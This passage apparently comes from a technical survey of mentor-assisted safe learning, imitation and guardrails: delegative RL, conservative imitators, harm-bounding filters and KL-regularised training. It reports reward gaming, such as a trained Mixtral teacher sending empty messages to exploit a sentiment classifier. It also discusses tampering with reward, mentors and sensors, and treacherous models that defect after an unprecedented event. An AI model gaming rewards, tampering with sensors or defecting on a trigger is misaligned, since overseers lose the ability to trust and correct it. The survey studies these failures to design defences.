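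For the theorem to guarantee worst-case regret of at most 1%, the agent would have to plan about 10⁸ · N⁶ steps ahead, where N is the number of hypotheses, even with the remaining constants set to 1. Ten hypotheses would require 10¹⁴ steps. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about the world make about a million hypotheses, which would require 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent might do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything useful for realistic lists of hypotheses.

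### How good does the mentor have to be?

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), required more of the mentor. Only the mentor knew the rewards, and it had to be approximately rational, choosing the best action most often and very bad ones extremely rarely. But unlike a sane mentor, it could occasionally make mistakes. The result applied to almost any kind of environment.

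The mentor also had to know the true environment, at least in effect, because in cases like Heaven or Hell someone has to know which world is real. Kosoy also considered a mentor who has only beliefs about it. If the agent's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the agent's performance approaches the best that someone with those beliefs could achieve. Kosoy sees this as a way to give the agent a designer's knowledge without writing it into a prior by hand.

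*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) requires the advisor to be sane instead of rational. The agent now sees the rewards itself, and the environment has to be a finite Markov decision process. Total regret over n steps also grows faster, as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3).

The post also extends the result to a countably infinite set of hypotheses. Regret still goes to zero under each hypothesis as γ approaches 1, but no single rate holds for all of them. An ordinary Bayesian agent that can delegate and maximizes expected value also achieves this if its prior gives every hypothesis some weight. This is because no agent has lower prior-weighted average regret, and the Bayesian agent's regret under a hypothesis with prior weight w is at most 1/w times that average.

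The result covers worlds with traps. In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen suggested that it covers only worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, which would exclude traps. He pointed to a step in the proof which assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. But this step only removes states that could never occur. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can reach both states from the start, and one of them is still a trap.

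### Protecting the reward and the advice

An agent might tamper with its reward signal, manipulate its mentor, or replace its mentor. Kosoy calls the resulting states *corrupt* and assumes nothing about how the mentor behaves in them. In every other state, the mentor must be sane and must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. There must also be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption, and the hypotheses must agree about rewards wherever they agree that there is no corruption.

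The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that gives zero reward forever. This makes corruption another trap, so the existing theorem applies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that the agent's reward and advice channels will never be corrupted under these assumptions. "Never" is slightly too strong, since the agent could still drop the true hypothesis. MIRI adds that the same protection covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

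Kosoy admits that the requirements are unrealistic for humans. The mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, so the model doesn't cover an agent that prevents catastrophes its mentor can't handle. If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay loses some long-run value, and a sane mentor would have to respond perfectly.

### When the mentor can't prevent the catastrophe

Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes this by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, things can go wrong with probability δ at each step, either because disaster strikes or because the mentor makes a mistake. Otherwise the mentor must behave sanely. If the best policy needs τ steps on average to reach safety, and α stands for 1 − γ, the agent's regret is of the order

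max(δ/α, 1) · (τα)^(1/4) + τδ.

The last term reflects the chance that a disaster happens before even the best policy can reach safety. The rest is the loss from learning, which increases by a factor of δ/α if a disaster is likely within the agent's planning horizon.

The post gives an example that works like a shutdown code for a failing reactor. The code has n binary digits, and at each step the reactor explodes with probability of order 1/n⁵. Submitting a wrong code also makes it explode. The mentor types and deletes digits at random. If the right code appears, the mentor submits it with probability ε, and almost never submits a wrong one. For a code of 100 digits, a random search would take about 10³⁰ steps, so the mentor alone would almost certainly fail.

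The agent can type a likely code and leave the mentor to submit or delete it. For a code of n digits, the agent's chance of catastrophe is at most of order n^(−1/4), which goes to zero slowly as n grows. Ignoring constants, this bound is still 10% for a code of 10,000 digits.

Much of the agent's advantage comes from its list of hypotheses. The list has the same number of candidate codes however long the code is, while the mentor wanders among 2ⁿ possibilities. The agent succeeds because someone has already narrowed down the candidates and the mentor can recognize the correct code.

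Once the agent reaches safety, the mentor has to be fully sane again. Kosoy considers this assumption reasonably realistic. It requires only that the agent can, without destroying much value, bring about a situation that the mentor would endorse and in which there is no looming disaster that only the agent could prevent.

### Limits, and another result with help

The designers have to set η and T for a particular planning horizon, so they need to know in advance how patient the agent should be. They also need a finite list of hypotheses to get a rate.

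The restriction to finitely many states is harder to remove. Suppose an agent stocks a spacecraft for a one-way trip, packing one crate a day from either of two suppliers. After launch, every crate from one of the suppliers turns out to be useless. Each bad crate loses the agent only one day of supplies, so a mentor who picks suppliers at random never makes a large mistake. But the agent can't learn before launch which supplier to use, and it can't replace the crates afterwards. Without a limit on the number of crates, this world has infinitely many states, because its state includes how many crates came from each supplier.

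In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), by Maillard and colleagues, the agent specifies a policy and requests a trial run of it instead of asking a mentor what to do. It therefore doesn't need a sane mentor, but someone must be able to provide the trial runs. For a large class of environments with traps, regret grows with the square root of the total number of steps, and the number of steps in trial runs grows only with the logarithm of that total. Ignoring constants, an agent running for a million steps would lose about 1,000 steps' worth of reward and use about 14 trial steps.

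Plaut and colleagues know of no other earlier work that uses outside help to bound regret on reward in environments with traps. They note that with finitely many states and enough time, an agent can ask for help in every state. They also say both regret bounds grow linearly with the number of states. Kosoy's formula doesn't contain the number of states, though that number can affect m, the loss from a recoverable mistake.

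*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* has since dropped the restriction to finitely many states, but it compares the performance of its agent only with that of the agent's mentors, not with that of the best possible policy.

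## Can the same prior-based bound protect an imitator or filter another agent's actions?

The agents described so far all try to earn reward, but the martingale bound on the posterior of the truth doesn't depend on this. Researchers have also applied it to an imitator, which tries to act as its mentor would, and to a guardrail, which checks the actions that a separate agent proposes. In both cases, the truth must still have positive prior probability. For the imitator, the truth is only the mentor's policy, so the imitator doesn't need a list of possible worlds.

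### A conservative imitator

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator whose environment never restarts. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash.

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the imitator has a countable list of mentor models and learns about them only when the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

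1. It ranks the models by posterior, starting with the most probable.
2. It keeps a model if the model's posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps are the top set.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to the mentor taking it.
4. It takes each action with this lowest probability, and uses the leftover probability to ask the mentor.

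Suppose an imitator handles prescriptions for a pharmacist and has three models of what the pharmacist would do.

| Mentor model | Posterior | Refill | Phone the doctor | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, model C falls just short of the top set. The lowest probabilities in A and B are 0.60 for a refill, 0.20 for a phone call and 0 for a refusal. They add up to 0.80, so the imitator asks the pharmacist 20% of the time. With α = 0.01, model C is in the top set. The lowest probability for a refill drops to 0.10 and the total to 0.30, so the imitator asks 70% of the time.

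Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, the agent decides whether a restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, and says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and feature. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, mentor models. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one.

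With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

The imitator was very cautious along the way. After 1,000 steps in one run, nearly all the posterior for one client was on a model that gave a particular recommendation a probability of 2/9. The imitator instead used the probability of 1/9 from a rival model that had about one four-millionth of the posterior.

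### What the imitator guarantees

The combined posterior in step 2 is never more than 1, so any model with a posterior of at least α is in the top set. If w is the prior on the mentor's true policy, the martingale bound gives

P( the true policy is always in the top set ) ≥ 1 − α/w.

In the restaurant problem, if all the models start out equally likely, the chance that the true one ever drops out is at most about five in a billion.

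While the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. The mentor may also take that action when the imitator asks for help, so if θ is the probability of asking, the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ) times the mentor's. In the pharmacy, if model A is true and α = 0.1, the imitator phones the doctor by itself 20% of the time. It also asks 20% of the time, and the pharmacist then phones in a fifth of those cases. The total is 24%, or 1.2 times the pharmacist's own rate.

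This avoids two problems with the earlier designs. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent picks heads more than half the time when its mentor flips a fair coin, whereas the imitator's choices converge to the mentor's. Kosoy's delegative agent can take any action the mentor might take, so it could regularly repeat a mistake that the mentor makes one time in a million. The imitator would make that mistake at most about as often as the mentor does. However, the imitator doesn't learn to outperform its mentor.

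The number of queries is limited by

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and the sum runs over all steps. The probability of asking must therefore shrink, but the imitator may never stop asking. If it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the cubes would have a finite sum, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The cube appears because the proof limits the squared disagreement between models on steps where the mentor acts, and the mentor acts only a fraction θ of the time. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

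Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of bad events that unfold over many steps. They assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and that the mentor's behaviour doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions. If the mentor would never cause an event, the imitator won't either, as long as the true policy stays in the top set.

In practice, the theorem protects against events that the mentor would never cause, but its guarantee is much weaker for events that the mentor would cause with a small probability p. The factors (1 + θ) multiply over time, and the proof limits queries only on average, so a rare event could coincide with an unusually long run of queries. If s is the right-hand side of the query bound, the proof gives a meaningful guarantee for the first t steps only when p is below about exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.1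 and 100 steps, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹.

### Models that go wrong only once

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents the imitator as a defence against bad models that predict the mentor well until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great damage. The imitator guards against them by querying the mentor whenever plausible models disagree.

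In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could require a huge number of queries. Suppose there are N equally likely models of a mentor, who has to make N decisions. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the others. Usually the dissenting model is wrong, but on one unknown decision it is the true model, and all the others predict a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to query the mentor on all N, which is 1 divided by the prior on the truth.

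Cohen replied that real data would rarely be so unhelpful, at least at first. Most false models would get an ordinary observation wrong, so each early query would eliminate a large share of them. Eventually only models that predict well would remain, and the important quantity would then be the prior weight of the treacherous models relative to that of the truth.

Kosoy sketched an algorithm based on this ratio. If the total prior is at most m for treacherous models and at least w for the truth, then roughly log(1/m) + m/w queries are enough for a deterministic mentor. The imitator acts alone when all the remaining models predict the same action, or when the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than m, a margin that treacherous models alone can't produce. Christiano accepted that this settles the question for deterministic mentors, but thought there was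 a significant chance that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

### Filtering another agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues apply the same bound to a guardrail. Another agent proposes an action, and the guardrail blocks it if the probability of harm might exceed a threshold C. The true probability of harm is unknown, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on it.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it goes by whichever member predicts the most harm. However, a large committee will usually include someone who thinks any given action is dangerous, so the guardrail should consider only theories that are plausible enough.

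How it should do this depends on the data. The simplest case is *i.i.d.* data, where each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. With enough i.i.d. data, the true theory gains the highest posterior and keeps it. From then on, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and pick the theory with the largest product. This theory must predict at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no higher.

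This result doesn't say how much data is enough. It also doesn't fit most agents, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

For data of any kind, the guardrail can use the imitator's top set, with theories of the world in place of mentor models. If α is smaller than δ times the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the top set,

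at every step and for every action the agent might propose. With a prior of one in a thousand on the truth and δ = 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁵.

A weaker version uses the martingale bound directly, without the top set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δ times the prior on the truth. With the same numbers, that divisor is 10⁻⁵. If one theory has a posterior of 0.5 and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, the bound is already at least 50, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Using the top set avoids this problem because it only requires comparing probabilities of harm, but the top set is harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

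### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the 10 arms had a random subset of 10 possible features. A hidden vector, one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and each reward also included random noise.

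If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Whose estimate of harm it compares with C | Result |
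|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | All theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at small C. Frequent deaths at larger C, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| I.i.d. | The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, although its assumptions did not hold |
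| General | The most pessimistic theory in the top set | Depended strongly on α |

With α near 0, the general guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even at larger values of C. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1, a high α led to so many early deaths that the reward began to fall. Intermediate values of α gave results similar to those of the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

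The cheating guardrail shows that an accurate estimate of harm is not enough to keep an agent safe. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent that takes 25 actions dies with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The theorem limits the chance that the guardrail ever underestimates harm, but the risks of the actions it allows still add up. Designers therefore have to account for the length of the agent's life when they choose C.

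In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had the agent choose arms at random, with no guardrail blocking its choices and no explosions, and compared the general guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the theorem guarantees. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

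However, the overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm. A guardrail can therefore have a good overall record and still fail on the dangerous actions it is meant to block.

A small α can cause overcaution, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

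### Harm and recorded harm

The guardrail learns about harm from recorded data. Suppose a chemical plant uses a gas sensor to detect leaks. Under one theory, harm occurs when gas escapes, and under another, it occurs when the sensor reports a leak. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes. The guardrail therefore can't learn which theory its designers meant, even from perfect records.

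If the agent covers the sensor and gas escapes, the record shows "no leak". The second theory predicts this, so the posterior of the first theory tends to fall, perhaps dramatically. The guardrail then puts more weight on the wrong theory because of the event it was supposed to prevent.

The top set offers some protection before that happens. Bengio and colleagues show that as α goes to zero, the probability that both theories stay in the top set until the record first fails goes to 1. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. The protection applies only the first time, as in Cohen and Hutter's theorem about precedent.

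*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different guardrail. The system estimates posterior probabilities and withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level when the system stays silent. If the chance of harm is 1% when the system stays silent and 2% when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 0.7. The comparison with silence matters when some harm is likely whatever the system does, because a fixed threshold could then block every answer.

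This guardrail relies on the posterior average instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory, so its guarantee is relative to the posterior. If the data are too limited to reveal a hazard, the system can report its posterior accurately and still fail to block the hazard. The paper leaves open whether real datasets contain enough information.

### Why staying close to an ordinary imitator can fail

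Averaging over theories causes a more specific problem when the agent being restrained is a capable optimizer. A common way to train language models is to reward good answers while penalizing the model for drifting too far from a base model, which imitates human text. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*. For a new policy π and a base policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / β(x) ),

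where the sum runs over everything π might do. If β gives some behaviour a probability of zero, any policy that might show that behaviour has an infinite divergence. If β gives it a probability of q, a policy can make the behaviour certain at a cost of log(1/q). With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain something that the base model would do once in about 22,000 tries.

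This would rule out anything the trusted humans would never do if the base policy were the humans themselves, but it is only a model of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make the method fail. Suppose the humans never press a certain button, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans.

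More training data doesn't necessarily help, for a reason that resembles the proof about precedent. For any simple event E that has never happened, each mentor model on the imitator's list has a counterpart that behaves identically until E and then pursues the highest possible reward. If describing this switch takes 100 extra bits, the second model's prior is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the first's. No data from before E can distinguish the two models.

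After E, at least that fraction of the imitator's probability is on a policy that pursues reward by any means. The agent can adopt that policy for a total penalty of about 100 bits, or 69 nats, however long it goes on acting. A model that changes its behaviour after E gives Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent a reason not to cause E, but in an average over models, the same model lets the agent misbehave.

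As the data grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, so the switch takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The safe limit on KL divergence therefore hardly rises with more data.

### A teacher who says nothing

The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers all computable models. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, a nearly state-of-the-art language model at the time. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, who was played by a copy of Mixtral without this additional training. The agent's reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated each of the student's replies. Over a 256-token chat, the agent could diverge from the base model by a total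 of 10 or 20 nats.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Empty messages are short, so the agent could fit in many of them. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few messages. After that, even the base model would be likely to continue the chat with empty messages.

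Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of chats and preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer chats with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A limit on the average divergence per token would not prevent this, because that average falls as the chat gets longer.

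Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real chats includes a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole argument. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the agent didn't find it by waiting for an unprecedented event, and its silence was rude but did no catastrophic harm.

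### Staying close to a pessimistic imitator

The repair is to replace the average with the minimum, as in the conservative imitator. While the true mentor policy μ is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator ν gives every behaviour a probability no higher than μ does. Since a smaller β(x) makes the divergence larger,

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the mentor, so the agent will never do anything the mentor would never do. Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ when α is smaller than δ times the prior on μ.

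The minimum probabilities may add up to much less than 1, in which case there may be no complete policy close to the imitator. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally ask a person for help. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think a collection of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

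Even a perfect version would limit what the agent can achieve. On a forum post that shares the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another points out that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic, rather than the best possible.

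*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that needs neither a prior nor a true model. It takes k models, of which at least s should be safe, though nobody has to know which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

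An output rarely gets through if only an unsafe model is likely to produce it. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If three of five models each have a one-in-a-million risk and R is 10, the chance of an unsafe output is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other two models do.

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and it depends on having several safe models rather than on prior mass on the truth. How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the models overlap. If it has a 20% chance of accepting an output in each round, it abstains about 11% of the time with R = 10 rounds. With a 1% chance per round, it abstains about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even safe models may overlap very little because of idiosyncratic differences in their training.

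## How does similarity between situations limit the damage of a mistake?

An agent that relies on similarity will sometimes take the wrong action, but it limits the harm by acting alone only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a nearby situation. Plaut and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is enough to avoid catastrophe. A Bayesian agent, by contrast, is protected as long as the true hypothesis stays plausible.

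### The local generalization condition

At each step, the agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers describing its situation. It then takes an action y and gets a payoff μ(x, y), the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. Write π(x) for the action the mentor would take. *Local generalization* means that some number L satisfies

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of situations x and x′.

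- μ(x, π(x)) is the payoff now if the agent does what the mentor would do now.
- μ(x, π(x′)) is the payoff now if the agent does what the mentor would do in the other situation.
- ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

Both payoffs are for the same situation x, and x′ only supplies an action. The overall level of risk can therefore jump between neighbouring situations, as long as the mentor's action for x′ is about as good in x as the mentor's action for x. The condition restricts only pairs of situations in which the mentor acts differently, because otherwise the left side is zero.

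Suppose a drone pilot lands in winds of up to 25 km/h and diverts in stronger winds. If L is 0.01 percentage points per km/h, landing can be at most 0.02 percentage points riskier than diverting in a 27 km/h wind, and at most 0.35 percentage points riskier in a 60 km/h wind.

The more familiar Lipschitz condition limits how fast the payoff of a fixed action changes between situations. If the mentor always picks the safest action, this implies local generalization with a constant of 2L. The proof moves from x to x′ and back:

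μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, π(x′)) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ μ(x′, π(x)) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − 2L‖x − x′‖.

The middle step holds because π(x′) is the best action at x′. The other two steps use the Lipschitz condition.

### Payoffs that nobody observes

The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, both computed on the inputs the agent meets. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the regret is 0.5%, the agent avoids it with probability 98.5%.

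This measure is useful only if the mentor is fairly safe, because every agent has low regret compared with a mentor who is almost sure to fail. In slides for a 2025 conference, Plaut and colleagues subtract the logarithms of the products instead. If the mentor survives with probability 1% and the agent with probability 0.01%, the plain difference is less than one percentage point, but the difference in natural logarithms is 4.6.

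The agent never sees its payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's actions. For example, a drone's safe landing doesn't show whether the risk of a crash was 0.1% or 10%. Because the payoffs can't affect what the agent does, any bound on its regret holds at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

### Why smoothness alone fails

Local generalization limits the damage of a mistake, but the agent can't use it to work out which action is right in a region where it has never asked. To show how much this matters, Plaut and colleagues consider random inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. They cut the range into f equal sections and flip a coin for each section to decide which action is right there. The right action has no risk, and the wrong action has a risk of L times the distance to the nearest edge of the section. This risk is highest in the middle,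 at L/(2f).

The condition holds because any situation where the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge. But the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. If it makes far fewer queries than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them, and on average half its guesses are wrong.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps, roughly the square root of their product. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that, for L = 1, the agent would survive with a probability of at least about 61% even if it were wrong every time. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask in every section.

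With a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, this gives about 31,600 sections. A single mistake carries a risk of at most 0.0016%, but the agent makes about 480,000 mistakes, so its chance of survival is about 2%. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, its chance of survival is about four in a million. The mentor would survive with certainty in both cases.

By the same argument, the worst-case regret of any agent that makes a sublinear number of queries approaches 1, the highest possible value, as the horizon grows. This is true even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

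### Assuming that the mentor's policy is learnable

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's choices in different sections are unrelated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. They use two standard measures of simplicity, both for problems with two actions:

- The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions.
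- The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner.

Some policies land up to a certain wind speed and divert above it. The class of all such policies has VC dimension 1, because none of them diverts at 10 km/h and lands at 20 km/h. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can always present a wind speed between the highest one where landing is known to be right and the lowest one where diverting is known to be right, and whichever action the learner picks can turn out to be wrong.

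The main theorem allows an adversary to choose the inputs freely if the class has finite Littlestone dimension. If the class has only finite VC dimension, the inputs must be *σ-smooth*, which means that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The adversary then can't keep picking inputs next to the border between two actions.

This brings back a form of realizability, because the mentor's true policy has to be in the class, just as it has to be on the conservative imitator's list. The agent still needs no prior and no list of possible worlds, and the class can contain uncountably many policies.

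### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method called *Hedge* with a check for unfamiliar situations. Before it starts, the agent replaces the policy class with a finite set of policies that approximates it closely, and gives them all equal weight. It then does the following at each step:

1. With a small probability p, it asks the mentor as a random check. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
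2. If it doesn't make a random check, it draws a policy at random according to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
3. It finds the nearest remembered situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that situation is within a distance r, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and remembers the answer.

Suppose r is 5 km/h, and the agent remembers that the mentor landed at 12 and 18 km/h and diverted at 35 km/h. The wind is now 21 km/h. If Hedge proposes landing, the nearest landing is 3 km/h away, so the agent lands. If Hedge proposes diverting, the nearest diversion is 14 km/h away, so the agent asks. The situation at 18 km/h is close, but it doesn't count because the mentor landed there.

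Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check keeps each one cheap. If the agent takes the wrong action by itself, the mentor took that action somewhere within a distance r, so local generalization limits the added risk to L · r. The difference between two products of probabilities is never larger than the sum of the differences at each step, provided the factors in one product are never smaller than those in the other. Therefore

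regret ≤ L · r · (number of mistakes).

For a horizon of T steps, the agent uses r = T^(−2/(2n+1)), and the expected number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)). The mistakes become more numerous as the horizon grows, but their individual cost shrinks faster. If d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and D is the largest distance between any two inputs, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

expected regret is of order (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)),

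expected queries are of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · (d/σ + Dⁿ).

The factor 1/σ disappears in the Littlestone case. With a single feature, the regret bound shrinks as T^(−1/3) and the query bound grows as T^(5/6). With more than two actions, the agent can run a copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

The regret goes to zero as the horizon grows, but risk still accumulates within a single run. The designers keep the total low by choosing a smaller r for a longer run.

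### Where the queries come from

The random checks account for the largest power of T in the query bound. The agent makes other queries because it has to cover the space of situations with remembered examples. The number of examples needed grows with Dⁿ, so it rises exponentially with the number of features.

These examples can be less than r apart, even though the agent asks only in unfamiliar situations. In the drone example, the agent remembers a landing at 18 km/h but still asks the mentor when it proposes to divert at 21 km/h. If the mentor says to land, the agent then has two landings 3 km/h apart.

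The proof counts such queries as mistakes by Hedge, which are already limited in number. When Hedge's proposal matches the mentor's answer, the new example is more than r away from earlier examples of this kind with the same action, so only a limited number of them can fit in the space.

### What the agent needs to know

The agent doesn't need to know L, because the distance r depends only on T and n, and L appears only in the bound. Whatever L is, r eventually becomes small enough for the guarantee to be useful. But without some idea of L, designers can't tell whether the bound on the added risk for a given horizon is 1% or 50%.

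The agent needs to measure the distance to its nearest relevant example, but it doesn't need to know how the features encode the situation. A detector that scores how unfamiliar an input is could therefore supply the distance. The bound holds only if the distances come from an encoding in which local generalization is true.

### Why learnability alone fails

Without local generalization, a learnable policy class isn't enough either. Plaut and colleagues again divide the range from 0 to 1 into sections, but now the mentor takes action 1 in a single secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any mismatch with the mentor is fatal. The inputs are uniformly random, and the mentor's policy comes from the class of intervals, which has a VC dimension of only 2.

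With a million steps, 1,000 queries and 31,600 sections, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of asking in the secret section. About 32 inputs will fall in that section, and if the agent always takes action 0 where it hasn't asked, one of them will almost certainly be fatal. Taking action 1 outside the secret section is also fatal.

As the horizon grows, the regret of any agent with sublinear queries again approaches 1 in the worst case. An ordinary learner would do well on this problem because it would be wrong on only a tiny fraction of the steps, but even a small number of mistakes is survivable only with local generalization.

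### An easier case than ordinary learning

With local generalization, an agent can handle some policy classes that an ordinary learner can't. One example is the class of policies that land when the wind speed is at or below some threshold. An adversary can force an ordinary learner to make unlimited mistakes on this class, but only by choosing wind speeds ever closer to the threshold, where mistakes do almost no harm.

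Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for problems with one feature, in which the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments with one action each. The agent divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, asks the mentor once in each bucket it visits, and reuses the answer there. After using a bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half. It keeps the old answer for the half where it asked before, and asks again in the other half when an input first falls there.

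Mistakes can happen only in a bucket that contains a border between segments. An adversary can aim at that bucket up to T/g times, at a cost of at most L/g each time. The agent then splits the bucket, so the next T/g mistakes cost half as much, and the ones after that a quarter as much. The total for each border is at most

(LT/g²) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

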